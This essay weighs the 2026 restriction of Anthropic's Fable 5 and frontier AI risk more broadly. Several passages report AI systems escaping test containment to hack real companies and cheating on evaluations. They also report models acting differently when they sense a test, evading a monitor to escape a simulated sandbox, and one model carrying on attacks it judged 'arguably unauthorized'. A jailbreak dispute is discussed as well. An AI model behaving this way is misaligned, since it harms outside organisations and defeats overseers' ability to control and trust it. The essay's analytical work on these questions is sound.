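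Other attacks show how fast the tools work. Microsoft investigated an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attackers reached subscriber records and planted malicious code on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers, whose tools traded stealth for speed and left obvious traces (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026).

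The harm so far looks like ordinary cybercrime. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) describes a September attack in which a ransomware gang combined human and AI hacking to steal financial data from a group of British schools. The attack was serious for the schools but nowhere near a catastrophe. However, it is weak evidence about what the strongest models could do in the wrong hands, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has no cybersecurity safeguards, only to invited organisations.

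### Biological weapons

Most of the public evidence on biology concerns models' knowledge. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models beat expert baselines by up to 60%, and by up to 90% at troubleshooting laboratory work. It draws on two years of testing that began in November 2023, so it predates Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The troubleshooting result is more worrying because published instructions rarely explain why an experiment has failed, and a beginner without a supervisor has few other ways to find out.

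Someone with a good answer from a model would still have to obtain the materials, do delicate work by hand, produce enough of the agent and spread it. To measure how much a model helps novices, researchers would need to give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare what each group managed in a laboratory with a harmless organism. A model's score against experts does not measure how much risk the model adds beyond the internet. It is also weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist, who needs less help but starts much closer to being able to cause a disaster.

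Developers take the biological danger seriously enough to guard against it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifiers. But a company may block requests about biology because it cannot rule out that its model would help an attacker, which is a lower standard than showing that it would. Analysts also lack a series of smaller AI-assisted biological attacks to study, though they have one for hacking. The case for restricting a model on biological grounds therefore depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome would be.

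### The containment failures of summer 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, in an environment that it had meant to cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got out and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems before attacking Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. An unreleased research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. OpenAI had intended most copies of it to work alone, but they left one another messages and divided up the work.

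OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion publicly by then, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until July 20.

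Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside evaluator had left the internet connection open by mistake, although Claude had been told in its prompts that there was none. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached the database of a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the only incident in which the model kept attacking after apparent evidence that the system was real.

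Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet. AISI deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a test, and the model tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project. The developer refused the code, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no resulting harm.

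### Rogue behaviour or poor containment

Many experts objected to headlines saying that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blames the company for sidelining "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argues in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that treating the AI as an independent actor shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI, whose staff had decided to relax the safeguards. An essay in Lawfare goes further and calls OpenAI's apology an advertisement, because unstoppable models make the company look better than a badly built test environment does. Woodward and Rogoyski also think that the models did what OpenAI had instructed them to do, and that no one had reliably enforced any limits on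 those instructions.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Häggström, in *Going rogue*, considers it the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels. Platformer reports that some safety experts believe the models had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's risk framework. The framework reserves that level for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Hugging Face is one company, and not an obvious example of a hardened critical system, so the incident alone does not meet the definition. But it shows that models can find and exploit unknown flaws in a working business's systems, which none of the simulated networks could show.

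Poor containment explains how the models got out better than it explains what they did next. In a fragment of the agents' written reasoning published by OpenAI, one agent noted that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside the scope of its task, but the agents attacked anyway. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, denies that the system went rogue in the science-fiction sense. But he said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that "this feels different", because the system had treated the internet as just another obstacle.

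In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepts both explanations for its own incidents, blaming lax operational security and two faults in the models. The models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. To see where such behaviour comes from, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated companies. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when it expected a good score for it. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. The experiment supports the view that training which rewards success however the model achieves it can produce a reckless system without any hostile intent.

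The Decoder reports that AISI found milder cheating in all five frontier models it checked. Without being prompted to, the models broke the rules of AISI's hacking tests in some runs, ranging from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

The summer's incidents were only partly a loss of control. The systems acted against their operators' intentions, but OpenAI began shutting down the runs once it noticed. A catastrophe would require a system that its operators could not stop, or one that did enormous damage before they noticed. OpenAI took more than a week to notice. The research model was never on sale, so restricting releases would not have kept it from attacking anyone. However, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public had been able to use since July 9, also took part, reproducing one of the exploits and copying private data. The public version differed from the one in the test largely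 in its safeguards.

### The case that the danger is exaggerated

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks the whole basis of the June restriction is unsound. In an essay for CEPA, he argues that AI makes hacking incrementally easier. Commercial software is full of exploitable flaws because companies have resisted safety standards for decades, and people have used automated tools to find those flaws for years. He describes Mythos as the latest and "perhaps noisiest" of these tools. By some estimates, it does in hours what other tools do in weeks, but Lewis counts at least four other countries that match or nearly match the United States in hacking ability. He credits the American advantage to the skill of the people using the tools.

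He also objects to the quality of the evidence. He argues that export controls work when officials base them on experience. Missiles and chemical and biological weapons have done damage that officials can point to, and he finds nothing comparable for AI. He thinks that if the intelligence agencies had such evidence, the government should have released some of it. He suspects that part of the alarm is public relations for Anthropic, since other companies have promoted themselves by announcing grave threats. He accepts that AI creates new risks, but says most of them appear to be incremental.

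Woodward and Rogoyski found that the AI-run hacking campaigns they studied exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, which feed software random input until it breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would help criminals, but fuzzers are now standard security tools. However, Carlini and colleagues also think that attackers could have the advantage at first, and restrictions that give defenders more time are meant for that early period.

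The obvious reply to Lewis is that a government that waits for a record of catastrophes can't act until one has happened. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a disaster as proof, but by itself it has the same weakness as the strong precautionary principle. A government therefore still needs some evidence that the particular danger is real.

Lewis's own comparison to missiles suggests how officials could get that evidence. A test launch can show a missile's range without an attack, and a simulated attack can show what a hacking model is capable of, provided that the simulation resembles a real target. AISI is now building test networks with active defenders and real-time responses to intrusion. If a model could take over one of those networks, including its industrial controls, officials would have much of the evidence that Lewis finds missing, without any disruption to real power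 or water supplies.

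## What can be concluded from the release of a single model?

Much of the argument since June has concerned one model, Fable 5. People have drawn four conflicting conclusions from it, but none of them follows from what happened, and part of what happened is still disputed. Some conclude that the model was dangerous, since researchers got past its safeguards, and others that the danger was imaginary, since nothing terrible happened. Supporters of the order can say that it worked, since the model came back safely. Opponents can say that it was never necessary, since the model came back after only 18 days.

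### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, the White House adviser who accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, made the administration's case on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking ability of Mythos. He argued that a bypass is hard to call minor if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon.

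Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it reviewed showed a few minor, already known flaws. When Anthropic later tried to reproduce the results with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

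The researchers got Fable 5 to do security work that it had refused when asked directly. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty, denies that this was a jailbreak. Anthropic had given her the underlying report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Defenders find, fix and test such flaws every day, and she argues that removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at defence.

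Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report. Their letter is therefore much weaker evidence about Amazon's finding than about what experienced people thought of the models.

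Anthropic and Moussouris agree that the finding was harmless but disagree about whether it was a bypass. Anthropic counts the finding as a minor jailbreak because the company had set Fable 5 to refuse such searches, even from defenders. The label matters less than whether the technique gave users anything they could not get elsewhere.

Anthropic has published test results on that point, and the government has published nothing. Anthropic is an interested party, and its results are limited because the researchers chose code they knew contained flaws, which is an easier task than searching a large program that may contain none. Anthropic's comparison is therefore good evidence that this demonstration revealed nothing special, but it doesn't rule out that the same technique would have got more out of Fable 5 on a harder task.

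Officials may have had other evidence. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion was correct, it was a reason to tighten access to Mythos, but it would not show whether Fable 5's safeguards were weak.

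### From a jailbreak to a dangerous model

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if releasing it would give attackers substantial help they could not get elsewhere. An official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then testers find a narrow jailbreak. How much the official should raise that estimate depends on how often testers find narrow jailbreaks in models that are not dangerous.

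In an invented example, testers find one in 99% of dangerous models and in 90% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 99 of those have a known jailbreak. Of the 900 that are not dangerous, 810 have one too. The chance that a model with a known jailbreak is dangerous is therefore

99 / (99 + 810) ≈ 10.9%.

The discovery has moved the official's suspicion from 10% to about 11%.

The real figures may make a narrow jailbreak even less informative. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, states that every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. If testers can find a jailbreak in every model, finding one in a particular model should not change anyone's view of it. Anthropic made a related complaint in June, saying that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks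 would halt nearly all new releases by every frontier company. This is a strong objection to singling out Fable 5, but it does not answer someone who thinks that all of these models are dangerous.

An official could learn much more from other findings. Suppose testers find a jailbreak that unlocks attacks no other available model can carry out, and that they find such jailbreaks in 50% of dangerous models but only 2% of the rest. Among the same 1,000 models, they would find them in 50 dangerous ones and 18 others, so finding one raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 74%. The time testers need to find a jailbreak is also informative. According to the UK announcement, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak within minutes in one generation of models but needed several hours in the next.

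Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. This warning was a better starting point for the case against the model than the jailbreak. Both sides therefore accepted that the underlying model was dangerous, and disagreed about how well the safeguards worked. The Center for AI Safety's argument that Fable 5 might be as risky as Mythos 5 depends on users being able to get past those safeguards easily. A narrow jailbreak supports that argument only if it makes a broader jailbreak more likely.

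### From a quiet release to a safe one

Fable 5 was open to the public for about three days before the order, and no catastrophe followed. Statisticians have a standard way to work out how much reassurance such a record gives. Let *p* be the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe. If releases are independent and all carry the same risk, the chance that *n* of them in a row pass without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

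(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

After a single release, the upper bound *p* is 95%, so one release without a catastrophe is compatible with almost any level of risk. The bound falls slowly as the number of releases grows.

| Releases without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the chance per release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty releases without a catastrophe would not by themselves rule out a 14% chance of one per release. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and nobody thinks the actual chance is 14%. People who believe it is far lower have other reasons, such as the difficulty of attacking a power grid.

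Rare and enormous losses are the hardest to learn about in this way. Suppose every release carried the 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss from the earlier example. Twenty releases would still have a 98% chance of passing without a disaster, and the average recorded loss would be zero until one occurred. Someone who initially thought the risk was equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or zero would still see a 49.5% chance that it was 1 in 1,000 after twenty releases without a disaster.

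Real releases also violate both assumptions in the calculation. They are not independent, because models from one company share training methods, classifiers and often underlying weaknesses. If twenty releases came from four families of five, and the models in each family were either all safe or all unsafe, the releases would count as only four trials, and the upper bound would be 53% instead of 14%.

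Releases also differ from one another, since each new model can usually do more than the last. Claude Opus 4.6 was poor at exploiting software flaws, so its record as a public model did not show what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic found a similar problem in its own training. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the company's documents, reports that about half of the environments in which Anthropic trained models to use computers either rewarded some form of cheating or left room for it. Older models had not found these ways to cheat, and Anthropic had not checked again with newer ones.

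### What 18 days offline can show

To find out whether the restriction worked, we would need to know what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online, which nobody can observe. The month would have been quiet whether the order prevented an attack or there was never going to be one. Researchers usually estimate a policy's effect by comparing many cases with and without it, but here there was only one order, and it covered two versions of the same model.

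Fable 5's safety record also covers at least three sets of safeguards. The model returned with the new classifier, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes as part of Anthropic's agreement with the government, so a safe return is weak evidence about how the original version would have fared. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed the safeguards again in August, so that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

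The short length of the restriction is just as ambiguous. Officials might lift an order after 18 days because the company had fixed a real danger, because they had found that there was none, or because the order had become too burdensome to maintain. CAISI's favourable verdict on the original safeguards is a better argument that the order was unnecessary, since it would mean that the new classifier only slightly improved an already strong system. But Anthropic is the source for that verdict, and even strong safeguards can fail.

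Some harm also takes months to appear. An attacker could have used Fable 5 in June to find a flaw and waited until winter to exploit it. The victim might never learn which tool the attacker used. Anthropic keeps customer traffic for 30 days, so by winter investigators might be unable to match the conversation to the attack. Even OpenAI took more than a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own models.

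The most worrying behaviour by a model in this family came to light after the controls had ended, and it had nothing to do with jailbreaks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs in AISI's July tests. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. The June dispute was entirely about what outsiders might do with the model, and neither side's account of it would have led anyone to look for this behaviour by the model itself.

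### Models that recognise a test

A government might not be able to avoid these problems by testing a model thoroughly before release, because tests can miss what a model is able or inclined to do. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

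A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and may not act any differently. Researchers also can't rely on counting how often a model mentions being tested, because it may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations but disclosed its awareness more often.

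There is some early evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, so the result may not apply more widely. Similarly, Anthropic's own audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model look better or worse.

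A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in use. It may behave better if it expects a grade for good behaviour. Mythos 5 behaved worse in AISI's July tests, where it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently attacked even where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. A clean result deserves less confidence if the model may have recognised the test.

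Monitoring a model after release can also miss incidents. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. If a smaller share of incidents is detected, a lack of reported incidents after a release becomes weaker evidence of safety.

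### GPT-2 in 2019

People who think the danger is exaggerated often bring up GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced this language model but published only a much smaller version. The company explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published larger versions in stages and released the full weights in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had published a replica.

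OpenAI warned about GPT-2 early, released the full model nine months later, and no disaster followed. Sceptics can call the warning a false alarm, but supporters of caution can reply that the staged release gave people time to prepare. OpenAI feared a gradual increase in convincing fake text, which would have been hard to measure and even harder to trace to one model. GPT-2 was also far too weak to find and exploit software flaws, so its release is weak evidence about models that can.

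One mistaken warning does not show that the person who gave it was unreasonable. If someone warns of a 5% chance of serious harm and is right about the odds, the harm will not occur 19 times out of 20. To judge a company's warnings, a critic would need to know how likely the company thought each harm was and look at many warnings together. OpenAI did not give a probability with its warning.

### More informative evidence

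The most useful way to test a disputed jailbreak is to give the same tasks to the restricted model, the strongest models already available, and people using ordinary tools. The tasks should include hard ones, such as searching a large unfamiliar program from start to finish, and the testers should have no stake in the result. Each model should be tested with the safeguards the public faces, to measure what users can do today, and without them, to measure what users could do after a serious jailbreak. If the government had published such a comparison in June, Anthropic's critics and defenders would have had much less to argue about.

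Incident data can help analysts assess the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, because most of them would require several steps. For an AI-caused blackout, analysts can measure how often attackers get into an electricity company's systems, how often they go on to reach the controls, and how quickly defenders remove them. Companies would also have to report failed attacks and how heavily people use each model. Otherwise a popular model will look more dangerous than a rarely used one. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme should produce some of this information, though only about safeguards.

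Forecasts help if people write them down before a release. Suppose a critic had given a 60% chance that someone would publish a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 within six months, and the company had given 10%. If one appeared, the evidence would favour the critic by six to one. If none appeared, it would favour the company by 90 to 40, or a little over two to one. Neither result would settle the matter, but both sides would have to count it, and neither could claim afterwards to have expected something different. Such forecasts have to be about fairly common events, because one about a catastrophe might go unresolved for decades.

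### What Fable 5.1 and 5.2 add

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, and neither has caused a catastrophe so far. If the three Fable releases were independent and alike, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per release would fall from 95% to 63%. The actual reduction is smaller because the models are closely related and have similar safeguards, and Fable 5.2 has been public for less than a month.

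The accompanying test results are more useful than the clean record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model had the strongest overall hacking ability of any the company had released. In an automated test, an attacking program with 400 tries got past Fable 5.1's safeguards 4.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. The review of the card adds that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from the model alone. With the safeguards on, Fable 5.1 performed about as well at hacking tasks as the older Opus 4.8. The June dispute lacked this kind of comparison, although Anthropic ran or commissioned most of these tests.

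Fable 5.1 also lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, so much of what alarmed officials in June became an ordinary feature less than three months later. Anthropic evidently shares Moussouris's view that defenders need this capability. The change is weaker evidence of whether the order was reasonable at the time, because defenders had spent the summer repairing software and other companies' models had improved.

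Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents of the summer, even though no catastrophe had occurred. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, which gave outsiders less chance to check it. AISI did get to test Mythos 5.2.

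In simulations like the July incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the company's newer models behave better. The newer models may be better trained, or they may more often recognise that they are being tested. To the extent that test recognition explains the drop, the drop overstates how much safer they would be in real use.

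## Does restricting one release lower the risk?

A release adds little danger if attackers can already do the same harm without it. Its marginal risk is the chance of catastrophe if the developer releases the model, minus the chance if the developer does not. Both chances also depend on rival models, ordinary hacking tools, defenders and their tools, and the developer's internal copy, all of which exist either way. The marginal risk is negative if a release would help defenders more than attackers, and blocking it then makes a catastrophe more likely.

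### What happens when a model goes offline

The June order cut off the public's access to Fable 5 and the Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5. Some members of the public may have been attackers, but Anthropic had picked the Glasswing partners because they defend important software. Cutting off the partners hindered attackers only if some had already gained access to Mythos 5, as the White House reportedly suspected a China-linked group had.

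Attackers who lose access to one model look for another. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report, writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that adversaries carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. She gives no usage data, but switching was easy because the government had not restricted GPT-5.5.

Defenders can switch too, but they lose whatever the blocked model did better. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, using Mythos Preview, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. At a partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. Some of the loss can outlast the restriction. Fable 5 came back with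 a stricter classifier, and Moussouris complains that some routine debugging, which defenders do every day, now goes to a weaker model.

Most work inside the developer continues when a release is restricted. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using either model, but it did not stop American employees from using them or training a successor.

### Adding substitutes and defenders to the test

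The basic test compares the expected loss that a restriction avoids, *p* × *L*, with its cost, *C*. It assumes that the restriction removes all of the added risk. Now let *s* be the share of that risk that comes back because attackers use substitutes, and let *D* be the value of the defensive work that the restriction prevents. The state should restrict the release if

*p* × *L* × (1 − *s*) − *D* > *C*.

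In the earlier invented example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss made the restriction worth $100 million. If substitutes replace 70% of the risk, the restriction is worth only $30 million. If it also weakens defence, at a cost of $20 million, the benefit falls to $10 million, which is less than the restriction's $60 million cost.

A larger possible loss reverses the verdict again, even if nothing else changes:

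| Possible loss | Expected loss without substitutes | After 70% substitution | After subtracting lost defence | Worth $60 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $30 million | $10 million | No |
| $300 billion | $300 million | $90 million | $70 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $300 million | $280 million | Yes |

The restriction breaks even if the worst plausible outcome would cost about $267 billion. Testers can estimate how well other models replace the restricted one, and accountants can estimate lost revenue. But nobody can say with any confidence whether the worst plausible outcome would cost $100 billion or $1 trillion, and the restriction is worthwhile only at the higher figure.

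However, a larger possible loss does not always favour the restriction. The table fixes the value of lost defence at $20 million, but defenders may be working to prevent the same catastrophe that the government fears, in which case their work is worth more as the possible loss grows. Suppose that defenders with the model would have removed 20% of the added risk. The restriction then avoids 30% of the risk by denying access but adds 20% through lost defence, a net reduction of 10%, and breaks even only at a loss of $600 billion. If substitutes replaced 85% of the risk instead of 70%, the restriction would increase the risk by 5%, and a larger possible loss would strengthen the case against it. Officials therefore need to know what attackers can use instead, and what defenders would lose, before they argue about how bad a catastrophe could be.

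### How replaceable the restricted models were

GPT-5.5 was a close substitute for Mythos Preview on at least one test. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, points out that GPT-5.5 took over AISI's simulated corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be luck, although a later version of Mythos Preview did much better. Krikorian adds that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai released capable open models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, around the time of the ban. He concedes that these releases do not prove parity with Mythos.

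How well these models replace Mythos depends on the task. Anthropic itself says that many public models can already find large numbers of software flaws, but that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The security writer Bruce Schneier denies in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Mythos is any better than other models at finding flaws, though his short post contains no test results. Anthropic's Firefox experiment suggests a much larger gap in exploiting flaws, since Mythos Preview wrote working exploits far more often than Claude Opus 4.6.

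Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who led the opposition to the order, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could not search the entire Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for security bugs. He said only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations of an exploit into fully autonomous attacks.

If Stamos is right, attackers could use substitutes for nearly everything Fable 5 offered them while its safeguards held, but for much less of what Mythos 5 could do. In that case, restricting Fable 5 would have denied attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere only if a jailbreak could unlock Mythos 5's abilities. The government never published evidence that a jailbreak could do this.

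### How much time a restriction can buy

Krikorian accepts that an export control can provide "friction and time". The timing of recent models suggests that a state that blocks one leading model gains a few months before attackers can find something similar elsewhere, and perhaps more for the rarest skills. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and by mid-June GPT-5.5 had nearly matched its first result on the simulated network. In late July, about three and a half months after the announcement, Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which had taken over the same network once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 still failed at the hardest exploits, so Anthropic's lead in that skill lasted longer. By September 1, OpenAI was saying that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead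 of IPOs* (2026).

The June order lasted 18 days. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which implies growth of about 9% over 18 days. The order therefore gave rivals little time to catch up, but it also gave defenders little time to prepare.

In the 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its sale abroad, but years of controls failed to contain it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, until the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Moussouris recalls that browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption in the meantime, which made data easy to steal. The comparison fits open-weight models best, because anyone can copy them. A programmer could rebuild an encryption method from a published paper, but training a frontier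 model takes an enormous amount of computing power. A control on a model that runs only on its developer's servers should therefore last longer, until a rival trains an equally capable model.

### Project Glasswing and the value of delay

A delay of a few months can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair software. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for this reason. When it launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread, potentially to people not committed to using them safely. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in early June.

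By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and most had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not publish how many of the flaws the partners found had been fixed.

Anthropic did publish figures for a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that this was early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before disclosure, and that it might have missed some patches. It also admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down its reporting.

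The backlog then grew. Counting flaws of every severity, Krikorian put the total at 1,596 reported and 97 patched by late May. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November 2:

- 37,966 possible flaws found by its models
- 6,376 reviewed by outside security firms, which confirmed 6,009
- 5,087 reported to maintainers, including some without review
- 629 patched

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers were fixing roughly 100 a month, so they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no new flaws. In 18 days they would fix about 60, and each patch would protect only the people who installed it.

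Critics doubt that the results are even this good. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's higher figure covers every patch Anthropic knows of. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean most of the flaws are not very useful to attackers, and if so, a delay would improve safety less than Anthropic suggests. But the count excludes the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public.

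The reports vary in quality too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were real but minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Each false report takes time that a volunteer could have spent on a real flaw.

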